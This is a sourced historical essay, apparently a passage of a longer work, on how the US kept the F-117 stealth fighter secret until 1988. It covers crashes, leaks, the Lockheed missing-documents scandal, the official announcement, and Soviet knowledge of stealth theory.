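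In the 1970s the Air Force had also moved a secret programme to Tonopah in which American pilots flew captured or secretly acquired Soviet MiG fighters. When a three-star general died in a Nevada crash in April 1984, sources told the press about a MiG-23 that Egypt had supplied, according to a report quoted in the Isegoria blog post *It would be another four years before the public had any idea*. Whether or not anyone intended it, the MiGs gave reporters another explanation for secret flying in the Nevada desert.

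### Training for an aircraft that did not yet exist

In *Skunk Works*, his memoir of running the Lockheed division of that name, Rich recalled that General David Jones, the Air Force's chief of staff, visited and told him to sacrifice efficiency, the schedule or anything else to prevent a leak. The National Security Agency took charge of communications between the factory, the test site and the Pentagon, and Lockheed received scrambled telephones and fax machines.

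The F-117 still reached service in about half the usual time. The Air Force normally developed an aircraft, then produced it, then trained a unit, which took a decade or more. With the F-117 it did all three at once. Whitley had to design a flight training programme for an aircraft he had never seen, so he went to Lockheed's plant in Burbank to question the engineers. They told him what the aircraft "should" or "probably" would do. The F-117 had no two-seat version and at first no simulator, so each pilot made his first flight alone. The group selected experienced pilots largely for this reason.

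Lockheed saved more time by borrowing parts from other aircraft, including the brakes of a Gulfstream business jet. These parts already worked, so Lockheed was confident enough to start production before finishing development.

In a speech marking the last F-117 delivery in July 1990, Rich (2009), in *Ben Rich's "Odd-Looking Flying Machine"*, said that Lockheed used proven components to reduce cost and risk. Familiar parts could also have disguised purchases. A supplier would have learned little from an order for F/A-18 engines or F-16 computers, because other customers bought them in quantity. But Rich did not mention concealment, so any help the parts gave with secrecy may have been a by-product.

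The programme's small scale made it easier to control. Rich credited small teams at the Air Force and Lockheed that did little formal reporting. The Air Force first asked for five aircraft, then twenty more. The 4450th had ten when it reached initial operational capability, and Lockheed then delivered about eight a year. At that rate, the hidden fleet grew by about forty aircraft between October 1983 and November 1988. A second squadron became operational in January 1987, and production ended at 59 aircraft.

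The main accounts disagree on several dates:

| Event | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Contract for the F-117 | November 1977, in Rich's memoir | November 1978, in Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| First delivery | June 1982, in Air & Space Forces Magazine | August 1982, in Air Force News |
| Initial operational capability | 26 October 1983, in Air & Space Forces Magazine | 28 October 1983, in the 37th Fighter Wing history |

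Only the first gap is large. Rich may have meant an early engineering contract, since he dates it a month before Have Blue first flew. The two-day difference over when the unit was ready barely changes the length of the secret period.

### Hiding the money

The F-117 cost $6.56 billion in all: nearly $2 billion for development, $4.27 billion for procurement and $295 million for military construction. The Air Force did not release the total until 1990. The cost averages about $550 million a year over the twelve years from 1978.

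The Pentagon treated even totals like these as sensitive. Maroni (1989), in *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget*, a briefing paper for Congress, gives the official argument that spending figures could show an adversary which fields of research the United States had chosen and whether it had made a breakthrough. She also describes several ways to hide spending. Some programmes had no public figures at all. Others appeared under names that explained nothing, such as an Air Force research project called BERNIE. A secret feature could also be funded with money that Congress had approved for an ordinary weapon. The F-117 was called "Senior Trend" in classified budget documents. Maroni deliberately left out the "keys" to disguised entries, and her paper does not show where the public budget hid the aircraft's funding.

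Outsiders could still estimate the total secret budget. Independent analysts put it at $5.5 billion for 1981 and between $24 billion and $35 billion in the request for 1990, although these figures included some intelligence spending. Les Aspin, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that the stealth bomber and a new cruise missile accounted for a major part of the growth up to 1986. Anyone who noticed the increase could therefore attribute it to these two larger programmes without suspecting that a stealth fighter was already in service.

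The Pentagon also limited the number of inspectors. Under "carve-out" contracts, it excused the Defense Investigative Service, which normally checked contractors' security, from some or all inspections. The House Armed Services Committee reported that the service had never inspected a quarter of contractors' special access operations. This figure covers secret programmes in general, so it does not show how well the F-117 was supervised.

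### Who in Congress knew

In the late 1970s Jones told Rich that he doubted that ten people in Washington knew about the stealth fighter. Perry had briefed more than a hundred members and officials of Congress on stealth technology by the summer of 1980, but those briefings did not necessarily cover the fighter or its schedule. *The dark secret of black budget*, a magazine article from the following years, estimated that about 50 members of Congress knew parts of particular black programmes, and that only a handful of members and staff had broad access. It is uncertain how many of them knew that a unit in Nevada was combat-ready.

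Access within Congress depended mainly on committee membership. By 1989, when Maroni described the system, the Pentagon dealt with the Armed Services Committee of each chamber and the two Appropriations subcommittees on defence. The chairman and senior minority member of each, eight people in all, could see everything about the Pentagon's non-intelligence special access programmes. Other members of those panels attended hearings. Any other member of Congress needed a recommendation from a committee's leaders and the Pentagon's consent. A few committee staff had clearances, but Maroni found none with access to every programme. Members' personal staff generally had no clearances.

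Congress tightened these procedures in 1987 and 1988, so they were probably looser for most of the time the F-117 flew in secret. After acknowledging the aircraft, the Pentagon opened its F-117A programme data to any member of Congress who asked.

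## What leaked, and why was the aircraft acknowledged in 1988?

By the time the Pentagon acknowledged the F-117, newspapers had reported that Lockheed had built a stealth fighter and that the Air Force flew it at night from Tonopah. They got its name, shape and fleet size wrong. The leaks came from crashes, unnamed officials and a scandal over missing documents at Lockheed. Officials usually refused to comment, but some of their answers were misleading and a few were false.

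Much of the story was in print before the public first noticed a crash. In May 1986 the aviation writer Bill Sweetman wrote in the Washington Post, in *What You Don't See Is What You Get*, that the Pentagon was hiding at least 50 Lockheed strike fighters that had probably cost $40 million to $50 million each. He was right about the builder and the type of aircraft, two and a half years before any official confirmed them. He overestimated the number of aircraft and underestimated their price, which works out to about $72 million each from the procurement total the Air Force later released.

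### The crash near Bakersfield

Major Ross Mulhare took off alone from Tonopah in an F-117 at 1:13 a.m. on 11 July 1986. According to The X-Hunters, whose website reconstructs the accident, his navigation lights were on and the aircraft carried reflectors so that air traffic controllers could follow it on radar. The controllers thought it was an A-7 because the Air Force had told them so. About half an hour into the flight, Mulhare turned away from the lights of Bakersfield, California, towards dark mountains. Investigators concluded that he had lost his bearings with nothing to see outside. The aircraft dived steeply into a canyon, and he died without trying to eject.

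The impact started a forest fire, which the Air Force could not hide. The Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Jet Believed to Have Crashed* reports that about 100 county and Forest Service firefighters contained the 150-acre blaze by 8 a.m. A convoy of a dozen Air Force vehicles arrived two hours later. The Air Force declared the site and the airspace above it a "national security area". Guards with M-16 rifles kept reporters four miles away, and civilian aircraft had to stay above 8,500 feet. Officers ordered local officials to say nothing, and firefighters had to sign secrecy agreements. One firefighter still told a reporter that he had come within a quarter of a mile and seen no wreckage, "just a big black spot on the side of the hill".

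The cordon protected debris that could have revealed the F-117's coating and construction, but it also convinced reporters that the aircraft was exceptional. Spokesmen confirmed only that an unarmed plane had crashed and killed its one occupant. Senior officers at the Pentagon then said that it was not a stealth bomber but would not say whether it was a stealth fighter, so reporters could infer that it was. A congressional investigator told the newspaper that the aircraft was "clearly" Lockheed's stealth fighter.

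Crashes inside the Nevada ranges had caused far less trouble. The first production F-117, flown by a Lockheed pilot, crashed on take-off in 1982, and Los Angeles Times reporters had heard only rumours that two to four of the aircraft had been lost in the state. No civilian had seen those accidents and no pilot had died in them. Mulhare, however, crashed on public land, and the Air Force had to announce his death. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls his crash the first serious crack in the programme's secrecy.

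### About 50 aircraft called the F-19

On 22 August 1986, six weeks after the crash, the Washington Post reported that the Air Force was flying about 50 stealth fighters at night and keeping them in desert hangars near Tonopah. The European Stars and Stripes (1986), a newspaper for American troops, carried a summary the next day. Within days, the Sacramento Bee had also described the base.

The Post's unnamed defence sources said the 50 aircraft were combat-ready. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the true figure was about half that. Lockheed had delivered 52 by November 1988 at roughly eight a year, which implies it had delivered somewhat more than 30 by the time of the Post's article. The sources may have counted aircraft on order, or repeated the number Sweetman had published in May. News reports were still giving the figure as 50 late in 1987, and it became roughly correct only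 around the time the secret ended.

Almost everyone outside the programme called the aircraft the F-19. Mark Dougherty, a former F-117 pilot, says in *Nighthawk Memories* (Rhodes, 2008) that this was probably the number it should have had in the Air Force's normal sequence. For years, people in the unit avoided its real designation even among themselves and called it "the Asset". Aviation enthusiasts in Air & Space Magazine's *A Short (Very Short) History of the F-19* conclude that "F-117" may come from the numbers the Air Force gave to the captured Soviet fighters it flew in Nevada, such as YF-110 and YF-113. An outsider looking for the next number in the fighter series would therefore not have arrived at "F-117".

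The best-known depiction of the F-19 was a 12-inch plastic kit made by Testor, an Illinois model company. John Andrews designed it from what he could learn and guess. According to Mental Floss' *The ’80s Toy That Was Considered a Threat to National Security*, the company wrote to the Air Force and Lockheed beforehand and offered to drop the project if they objected. Neither replied. An objection would have confirmed that there was something to protect, so silence was safer for both, whatever they thought of the design.

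Testor showed the kit at a hobby fair in January 1986, and interest grew sharply after the crash. Testor claimed the kit was 80% accurate, and Time reported strong sales among Lockheed workers who had worked on the real project. The company sold 750,000 kits in 1986 and 1987, worth about $7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Plans for Tiny Bombers*. Its spokesman said sales rose every time a member of Congress waved the model on television.

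The kit had a smoothly rounded body, like the stealth aircraft journalists had imagined in 1980, and none of the F-117's flat facets. Andrews was still right about the wider problem of keeping an aircraft secret. In a magazine item reproduced by The Past Presented, he remarked that "once an airplane comes out of the hangar, people find out about it".

### The missing documents at Lockheed

Ron Wyden, a Democratic congressman from Oregon, held up the kit in front of Lockheed's executives at a House hearing in July 1986. The National Interest's *The F-19 Fighter Never Was* quotes his complaint that something he was not allowed to see as a member of Congress was "now ending up in model packages". He wanted to know whether the model's designer, or Soviet spies, had seen classified papers that Lockheed could not find.

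The hearing took place because Lockheed had lost track of more than 1,400 documents from a special access program at its plant in Burbank. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), had agreed not to name the program in return for access to it, but the press reported that it was the stealth fighter.

GAO's *Information Security* (1986) shows how the problem came to light. In February 1986 the Pentagon's security representative at the plant asked for the previous 18 months of inventory reports. Lockheed could not produce them. It offered to count everything within a year and initially assigned fewer than three full-time staff. Around the same time, worried employees contacted a House subcommittee chaired by John Dingell. Lockheed then put 25 to 30 people on the count, which covered about 40,000 secret and top secret items and found 1,460 discrepancies between the records and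 the shelves.

Beyond careless filing, the auditors found that employees had signed forms certifying that they had watched the destruction of papers that were still intact. Others who could not remember what had happened to a document had filled in a form saying that someone had destroyed it a year or two earlier. Some documents had never been recorded, so an inventory would not show if they went missing.

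Lockheed looked after its ordinary classified records much better. The Defense Investigative Service inspected them twice a year, and Lockheed's staff took care to avoid a bad report. The Pentagon had exempted the special access program from these inspections, and its own representative at the plant lacked the time and experience to replace them. GAO had warned about such exemptions in 1983 and recommended that the service inspect special access contracts too. The Pentagon replied, among other things, that more inspectors would mean more people with access to the secrets. That is a real drawback for a program whose security depends on few people having access, but at Burbank the lack of inspections had left nobody able to say reliably where the secrets were.

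In August the Pentagon announced that it was withholding a substantial part of its payments to Lockheed for the project until it had approved a plan to fix the problems. The amount was classified. Donald Hicks, an under secretary of defense, told Dingell's subcommittee that the loss was a "near disaster", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Secret Data Loss Brings Halt in Lockheed Funds*. Hicks also said that investigators had traced all the top secret papers and that there was no evidence any document had reached a foreign intelligence service. Dingell said that one employee had lost his job for taking stealth blueprints home to impress his girlfriend.

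Lockheed distrusted its first inventory and began another that month. It now counted 58,643 secret and top secret documents, and the number of discrepancies tripled to 4,343. GAO's *Information Security* (1987) gives the results of the company's investigations:

| Lockheed's finding by July 1987 | Documents |
|---|---|
| Located | 925 |
| Probably destroyed by accident | 1,461 |
| Errors in the records | 519 |
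| Destroyed, with proper paperwork | 350 |
| Transferred out of the company | 291 |
| Removed by Pentagon staff without a record | 66 |
| Miscellaneous explanations | 145 |
| Unresolved | 586 |
| Total | 4,343 |

The Pentagon's representative at the plant rejected Lockheed's count of 586 unresolved cases. He added the documents that employees believed they had destroyed by accident and those with miscellaneous explanations, which raised the total to 2,192, just over half of all the discrepancies. He ordered Lockheed to keep those cases open for four years.

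Lockheed's repairs worked for new records. The company installed a computerised system, hired a new security director and cut the number of document stations from 53 to 23. GAO auditors checked 235 documents and could not find two, while a third lacked the signatures to prove its destruction. Lockheed's investigations of the old losses were weaker, and the auditors found faults in 33 of the 149 reports they read. One investigator, looking for copy 19 of a document, instead gave two accounts of what happened to copy 20, which had apparently been both destroyed and sent to another contractor. An Air Force headquarters office carried out four security inspections between June 1986 and June 1987, although the auditors had recommended using an outside service.

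The press covered the scandal heavily, but nobody showed that any missing document had contributed to a news story or a plastic model kit, or had reached a Soviet engineer. The kit's shape was wrong, which is some evidence that at least its designer, Andrews, had not seen the blueprints. The auditors could not judge how much damage a leak would have caused, because in 1987 Lockheed, at the Pentagon's request, withheld the information they needed.

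### Two crashes in one week

On the evening of 14 October 1987, a second F-117 pilot died when his aircraft hit the desert about 100 miles north-west of Las Vegas. This time the crash was on the Air Force's own range, but a fire again brought in a civilian agency. A dispatcher at the Bureau of Land Management told the AP that the Air Force had asked the bureau not to disclose the fire's location or size (*Stealth Missing*, 1987). A Pentagon official, speaking anonymously, said the aircraft was a stealth fighter. The spokesman at Nellis said the pilot had been assigned there, but refused to identify the aircraft or the pilot's wing.

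AP also had information from people who lived near Tonopah, who said that the flight line was quiet during the day but that loud take-offs and landings were almost constant at night. The report mentioned a longer runway and a row of small individual hangars, which were hard to hide but didn't reveal what the aircraft looked like.

Six days later an A-7's engine failed over Indiana. The pilot, Major Bruce Teagarden, tried to land at Indianapolis and ejected when he could not reach the runway. The empty jet hit a hotel beside the airport. The Los Angeles Times' *Air Force Jet Slams Into Airport Hotel, Killing 9* (1987) put the initial death toll at nine, and it had risen to ten by December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

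A military spokesman said that Teagarden had been testing the aircraft's electronic systems on his way back to Nellis. Reporters then found that he belonged to the 4450th Tactical Group, which they had already identified as Mulhare's unit. They also noticed that the group seemed to fly the only A-7s left in the active Air Force. Several experts publicly guessed that stealth pilots used the A-7s to keep up their daytime attack skills, because the stealth aircraft flew only at night.

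That guess was close, though the group also flew the A-7s at night and used them to accompany F-117s. The cover story had depended on outsiders not connecting the A-7 unit with the stealth fighter. Once the same unit name appeared after both accidents, its unusual aircraft became a clue.

| Subject | What the press published in 1986 and 1987 | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Lockheed's Skunk Works | Correct |
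| Base and hours | Tonopah, at night | Correct |
| Fleet | About 50, combat-ready | About half that in 1986 |
| Status | Sometimes operational, sometimes experimental | Operational since October 1983 |
| Name | F-19 | F-117A |
| Shape | Rounded, in the Testor kit | Flat facets |
| The 1986 crash | A chase pilot saw the aircraft explode in the air | Mulhare flew alone and hit the ground intact |

Outsiders were mostly right about what could be learned from neighbours, commuters and accident sites, but much less accurate about anything that required seeing inside a hangar. Even apparently good sources were not always reliable. The false account of the midair explosion came from someone the Los Angeles Times described as an Air Force source with knowledge of the crash, and a reader could not easily have distinguished it from the accurate claims beside it.

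### What officials actually denied

Pentagon officials mostly declined to discuss the aircraft when asked about these reports, rather than saying it did not exist, so "denial" describes their response only loosely.

| Official response | Example | Was it true? |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | Fred Hoffman, a Pentagon spokesman, on the Post's story of August 1986 | Nothing asserted |
| A partial answer | The aircraft that crashed near Bakersfield was not a stealth bomber | Yes |
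| Denial of a wrong name | Hicks told Congress that there was no F-19 programme | Yes, but misleading |
| A cover story | The A-7 unit at Nellis tested avionics | No |
| A false identification | Controllers were tracking an A-7 | No, when the aircraft was an F-117 |

Hicks came closest to a flat public denial. Asked in August 1986 whether the Testor kit could have come from the missing papers, he answered, "There is no F-19 program. It doesn't exist." He suggested prosecuting the toy company for false advertising. His denial was defensible because no aircraft had that designation, but most listeners would have understood him to mean that there was no stealth fighter. That same day, the Pentagon was withholding money from Lockheed for failing to protect the stealth fighter's papers. Dougherty relied on the same false name in private, where he could truthfully answer no when people asked whether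 he flew the F-19.

The cover stories were false. Kenneth Cody, who joined the group in 1981, recalls in Rhodes that for eight years he could tell people only that he worked on A-7 avionics, a subject he knew nothing about. The Air Force's statement after the Indianapolis crash was more serious because it was the public explanation for a flight that had killed ten people. The spokesman may have believed it, but a test of electronics was at best an incomplete explanation for the flight. Teagarden was also returning from a weekend away in Pittsburgh, about 70 miles from his home.

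No official in these accounts explicitly told the public that the United States had no stealth fighter. This fits Harold Brown's decision in 1980 to refuse to answer questions past a fixed point rather than discredit accurate reports. The Pentagon lied outright mainly to people who came near the aircraft in ordinary life, such as controllers and acquaintances. A lie to the whole country would have been much easier to expose after the next crash.

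The Air Force's refusal to acknowledge the stealth fighter looked increasingly strange as more became known about it. The Air Force was still refusing in 1988, when Time's *How Wobbly The Goblin* reported that pilots at an Air Force Association meeting in Washington were calling the plane the "Wobbly Goblin" because it was supposedly difficult to fly.

### The announcement of 10 November 1988

The Air Force acknowledged the aircraft in a short press release with one photograph, and the next day's front-page headline in Tonopah was "Surprise, Surprise—It Exists." The release, reprinted by Rhodes, gave the aircraft's correct name, its builder, the months of its first flight and entry into service, its unit (the 4450th) and its airfield at Tonopah. It also gave the number of aircraft the Air Force was buying (59) and the number Lockheed had delivered (52). These details corrected most of the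 press's factual errors. The release omitted the aircraft's dimensions, speed, range, weapons and price.

The official reason for acknowledging the F-117 was that it "can now be fully integrated into operational plans". Australian Aviation explained at the time that acknowledgement would let the aircraft fly openly by day alongside other American and allied aircraft. A unit that could fly only at night and had to be kept secret from most other units was difficult to include in a large exercise or a joint attack. These restrictions affected more aircraft as the fleet approached its full size.

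Air & Space Forces Magazine gave another reason in 1993. It said the Pentagon could no longer justify the expense of keeping the programme completely hidden because so much was already public by November 1988. This is plausible, but the announcement did not remove the largest visible expenses. Contractors' jets still flew the workforce to Tonopah every week, and workers still could not discuss their jobs. Any savings must have come from elsewhere, and the magazine gives no figure for them.

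The operational reason has firmer support because the Air Force acted on it almost at once. In December 1988 Colonel Anthony Tolin confirmed in the Los Angeles Times' *Wraps Off, Stealth Joins Day Shift* that F-117s had begun flying by day, although he would not give the date of the first flight. The same report called the aircraft one of the military's "worst-kept secrets". The leaks probably made the decision easier, since the Air Force gained much more freedom to fly by giving up a secret it had already largely lost.

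The announcement came two days after Americans elected George H. W. Bush president on 8 November. After the accusations against Carter in 1980, officials had good reason to avoid revealing a stealth aircraft during a campaign. That would explain the date, but the release does not mention the election, and the evidence for a deliberate delay is circumstantial. The announcement also came shortly before the Air Force unveiled the B-2 stealth bomber to 2,000 guests in California on 22 November. It would have been awkward to celebrate one stealth aircraft in public while refusing to admit that another had been in service for five years.

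### What stayed hidden until 1990

The Air Force carefully chose a photograph that showed the aircraft's facets, which ended the idea of a smooth, rounded fighter, but not its full outline. A journalist who attended the B-2's unveiling recalled the picture in Aviation Week's *1988* as a "single horrible quality photo". The Air Force similarly restricted the view of the B-2. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Force Draws Back Veil on Secret Stealth Bomber* (1988), guests could not look at the bomber from behind, presumably because the design of the exhausts would have helped an enemy detect it.

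Daylight flying made the F-117's outline much harder to hide. On 1 May 1989, Aviation Week's cover carried a telephoto picture of one in flight near Edwards Air Force Base in California. Some editors had thought the picture unusable, and the editor-in-chief had to overrule them, but it was clear enough for Michael Dornheim, one of the magazine's engineering editors, to estimate the wing's proportions. He calculated an aspect ratio, a measure of how long and narrow a wing is, of about 1.9, and concluded that such a stubby, swept wing probably made the aircraft less efficient in flight but might reduce its radar return from some directions. Within six months of the announcement, an outsider could begin to analyse the design from a photograph, which no one had been able to do with the Testor kit.

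The public display at Nellis followed on 21 April 1990. Aviation Week published its first exclusive close-up that August, when F-117s were on their way to the Middle East before the Gulf War. Other details remained need-to-know even within the Air Force. For example, the tanker crews who refuelled the F-117s on the first part of that journey did not receive the aircraft's refuelling data.

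## What did Soviet and Western intelligence know about stealth?

Soviet engineers had access to important theory behind the F-117 long before it flew. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev openly published part of the mathematics in a book in Moscow in 1962. After 1980, Soviet engineers also had Harold Brown's announcement that stealth worked and a steady supply of Western press reports. Their conclusions are harder to establish because most of the evidence comes from CIA analysts, and Air Force secrecy kept some of those analysts from learning much about the aircraft too.

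### Ufimtsev's theory of edges

When a radar beam strikes a metal aircraft, it drives electric currents through the skin, and those currents radiate the echo. An engineer who knows the currents can calculate the radar cross section. Ufimtsev (1962), in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, started from the usual approximation of the time, known as physical optics. It treats each illuminated patch of the surface as if it belonged to an infinite flat sheet. The current density on that patch is then:

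j⁰ = (c/2π) [n × H₀]

Here c is the speed of light, n is the direction perpendicular to the surface, and H₀ is the magnetic field of the incoming wave. The method sets the current to zero on the side facing away from the radar.

This works well in the middle of a large panel but fails near an edge, where the surface no longer resembles an infinite sheet. Ufimtsev wrote the true current as a sum of two parts:

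j = j⁰ + j¹

The extra current, j¹, comes from curves, bends, points and edges. At a sharp edge, it behaves like a wave that starts there and quickly dies away, so it matters mainly within about one wavelength of the edge. For a radar with a 3 cm wavelength, that is a strip roughly 3 cm wide along each edge.

There is generally no convenient formula for j¹, so Ufimtsev compared each edge with the edge of an infinite wedge, for which mathematicians already had an exact solution. He divided a body into simple parts and added up their echoes. He treated a cylinder, for example, as a section of an infinite tube, two flat ends, and a rim made up of many short wedge edges. He also corrected for waves that travel from one edge to another and scatter again, and compared his results with exact solutions and experiments.

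The F-117's panels reflect so little back to the radar that its edges account for more of the echo than they would on an ordinary aircraft. L. A. Vaynshteyn, who wrote the book's foreword, noted that the extra currents sometimes produce the main part of the scattered field, and that some of the results were of interest for radar.

The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, which studied foreign science and weapons, translated the book in 1971. The Air Force approved the 223-page translation for unlimited public release. Denys Overholser, a mathematician and radar specialist at the Skunk Works, later brought it to Ben Rich. As Richelson recounts from Rich's memoir, Overholser explained that Ufimtsev had shown how to calculate the echoes from a wing's surface and edge and combine the two accurately. Rich called it the "Rosetta Stone breakthrough" for stealth.

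The Soviet air force neither classified the work nor used it. Ufimtsev later moved to California to teach. According to The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth*, he shrugged when he heard what Lockheed had built and said that senior Soviet designers had been "absolutely uninterested in my theories". The newspaper dates his work to 1966, but the American translation gives 1962. In lecture slides, Ufimtsev (2018) says he introduced the term "physical theory of diffraction" at a symposium in Gorky that same year.

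Rich and Ufimtsev were both recalling events from many years earlier, and may have embellished them. But the book and its translation show that the theory was public. It was still far from an aircraft design. Ufimtsev dealt with strips, discs, cylinders, cones and spheres, and Lockheed needed Echo 1 and the Have Blue flights to get from those shapes to an aircraft. Soviet designers could have begun the same work earlier. If Ufimtsev's account is right, the reason they didn't is that nobody in charge wanted to.

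### What Soviet readers took from the Western press

In the summer of 1988, a few months before the Pentagon acknowledged the F-117, the CIA completed *US Stealth Programs and Technology* (1988), a ten-page memo on how the Soviets used Western press reports. According to the memo, Soviet specialists probably used the reports to develop similar weapons and direct their research on defences. They also used them to guide spying. An intelligence service can learn where to look from an article that names a contractor or a material, which is why Brown had refused to name contractors in 1980.

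Soviet authors relied heavily on one journalist, Bill Sweetman, who wrote about the hidden Lockheed fighters in 1986. The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter* describes a CIA memo that found his work made up 40% of the references to the American and European press in Soviet literature on stealth. The CIA's analysts considered him one of the most authoritative reporters on the subject. Before releasing the memo, the CIA removed half a page following the first mention of his name.

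In his Washington Post article *What You Don't See Is What You Get*, Sweetman explained that ordinary aircraft are ideal radar targets because their sides and tail fins present large flat surfaces at right angles to most incoming radar waves. A careful engineer could have concluded that the angle of a surface matters more than whether it is flat. That was a better clue to the F-117's shape than the smooth, rounded aircraft other journalists had imagined. Sweetman also gave cost estimates, which would have been more useful to a Soviet military planner than to an engineer. A planned stealth cruise missile was expected to cost about $7 billion, and a Northrop bomber programme might cost between $35 billion and $80 billion.

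The CIA analysts thought most press articles on stealth described well-established techniques taken from technical journals and books. Reporters also mixed facts with their own analysis, which probably helped keep the programmes mysterious and false rumours alive. The analysts estimated that special access controls had reduced the amount and quality of militarily significant reporting. Yet they believed the Soviets probably understood American stealth programmes well, through acquired Western technology, their own research and the press.

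These judgements are compatible if the Soviets understood the principles and purpose of stealth but lacked design details and performance figures. The American press was in much the same position.

The 40% figure counts references in Soviet literature, not how much of their knowledge the Soviets got from Sweetman. An author writing for an open journal could cite a Western magazine but not a stolen document, so Sweetman's share would look large even if spies had supplied the most valuable information. The National Interest reads too much into the figure when it attributes Soviet knowledge of stealth mainly to trade magazines and hobbyist books, because the CIA also credited acquired technology and Soviet research.

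Soviet readers also faced conflicting reports about whether stealth aircraft were in service. The Washington Post reported in August 1986 that about 50 were combat-ready. Five weeks later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1986) described the first operational American stealth vehicles as still to come. Soviet readers had no obvious reason to trust the newspaper over a specialist magazine close to the Air Force.

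### Espionage

Soviet intelligence had a well-funded programme for acquiring Western technology. According to the CIA's 1988 memo, it used covert operations, diverted exports, international trade agreements and open publications. Its main targets were American defence contractors and their overseas affiliates. Concern about this effort was already widespread in Washington in 1982, when the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* summarised CIA warnings that Soviet and East European services had been successful enough to threaten American security. The services were expected to pursue radars, lasers, computers and microelectronics, among other technologies.

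The CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction Applicable to a Future Stealth* (1984) states that technology useful for reducing radar echoes had already reached the Soviet Union. The analysts expected such transfers to help most with radar-absorbing materials, because progress there depended largely on trial and error. A stolen formula could spare Soviet chemists years of failed experiments. The analysts also noted Soviet interest in composite materials. The Soviets probably wanted these for other aerospace projects but could also use them to reduce radar echoes.

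Spying may have helped Soviet air defences directly. Weisskopf (1985), in *Soviet Radar Allegedly Stolen From U.S*, reported an allegation that the Soviets had stolen American technology for an airborne radar. When the Carter administration cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, officials said that Soviet progress with a new airborne radar would make it hard for the B-1 to survive. If the allegation was correct, stolen American technology had strengthened the case for building stealth aircraft.

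Two espionage cases were more closely related to stealth. William Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft, sold classified documents on American radars and missiles to a Polish intelligence officer until the FBI caught him in 1981. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at Northrop, tried to sell documents about the stealth bomber in December 1984 to two FBI agents posing as Soviet agents. Neither man worked for Lockheed, and their cases don't show that the Soviets obtained the F-117's design. Investigators also found no evidence that any of the documents missing from Lockheed had reached a foreign service.

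Satellites were a concern, as well as spies and journalists. According to a 1986 column in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Strategic Air Command expected that the Air Force might have to keep all 132 planned stealth bombers in hangars if Soviet satellites could photograph the aircraft clearly enough to reconstruct its shape in three dimensions. This would be difficult and expensive, and someone with a camera outside the base could still reveal the shape.

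A less obvious risk was that civilian air traffic control radars would track the bomber on training flights, and an analyst might piece together its radar signature from repeated recordings. One remedy was to make the bomber produce a larger or false echo in peacetime. The reflectors on the F-117 that crashed near Bakersfield would have similarly masked its true echo from anyone else who was watching.

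### What Soviet officers said in public

Soviet commanders knew that American weapons were improving quickly. According to The Moscow Times, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, published a book in 1982 that warned of the "accelerated pace" of American military science and argued that failing to adapt in time would have serious consequences. Ogarkov was writing about new weapons in general, so his warning doesn't show that he knew about the F-117.

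By 1986 the Soviet armed forces' newspaper, Krasnaya Zvezda, was writing about stealth by name and accusing the United States of using it as part of a policy of "economic attrition". American analysts similarly expected stealth to force the Soviets to buy a new and extremely expensive generation of air defences. Ogarkov also told the newspaper that a "qualitative leap" in conventional weapons would change how armies fought. Air & Space Forces Magazine took this as a reference to stealth, although he had not used the word.

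Soviet military writers disagreed about stealth. Wavell Room's *Moscow's Perspectives on the Evolution of US Stealth Technology* cites some in the late 1980s who were confident that existing air defences could deal with stealth aircraft. Others called for the Soviet Union to catch up urgently. In September 1991, after F-117s had bombed Baghdad, the defence minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, said that others were "far ahead of us" in such technology and that Soviet research had to speed up.

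Public remarks like these do not reliably show what officials privately believed. Wavell Room argues that Russian officials have often belittled stealth to reassure people at home and impress foreigners, and that it is hard to tell how much of what they say they believe. A minister who wanted money for research, on the other hand, had reason to emphasise the American lead.

None of these statements shows whether Soviet intelligence knew between 1983 and 1988 that a stealth unit in Nevada was ready for combat. The section on the Soviets and stealth in Richelson's collection contains only American documents, which record what American officials thought Moscow knew or might do. Those officials could have been wrong. A Soviet intelligence assessment from 1984 or 1985 would be much better evidence, because the most detailed press reports about the F-117 had not yet appeared by then.

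### American estimates of Soviet stealth

American intelligence also wanted to know whether the Soviets were building stealth aircraft of their own. In January 1983 John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, asked for a paper on the subject. A year later, intelligence officers were preparing a briefing on Soviet stealth for Senator Sam Nunn.

The CIA finished its paper in February 1984, using information available up to 1 November 1983, six days after the F-117 became operational. The analysts defined a stealth programme as one that combined body shaping with radar-absorbing materials to give a vehicle a truly low signature. They felt "certain" that the Soviets had no such programme in the 1970s, but thought they had probably stepped up their research in the early 1980s and might already have a development programme under way.

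The analysts judged Soviet theory from the country's open literature, which showed an understanding comparable to that in the United States. In practice, Soviet engineers had put radar-absorbing materials or paint on submarines, aircraft and missile warheads for about twenty years, with modest success. Their results fell short of the best American work but were improving.

The paper also forecast that before the end of the decade the Soviets would field existing aircraft and cruise missiles treated with radar-absorbent materials, which would reduce their radar cross section from the front by a factor of ten.

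| Soviet vehicle | Forecast frontal cross section after treatment |
|---|---|
| Bomber | About 1 square metre |
| Fighter | A fraction of a square metre |
| Cruise missile | Less than 0.01 square metres |

The analysts thought a tenfold cut would give a significant advantage in some engagements. But the cut they forecast was far smaller than the one Lockheed had achieved. If the F-117's cross section was close to that of a marble, the treated Soviet bomber would have been roughly 5,000 times as reflective, and the same radar would have detected it from more than eight times as far away.

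The parts of the paper that the CIA has released contain only thin evidence of a new Soviet programme. The analysts inferred it largely from the "obvious high US interest" in stealth, because they assumed the Soviets would respond. They warned that a programme could be well advanced before American intelligence noticed it. Treated aircraft would look almost the same as before, so photographs would help little. At least ten pages of the paper remain secret and may contain stronger evidence.

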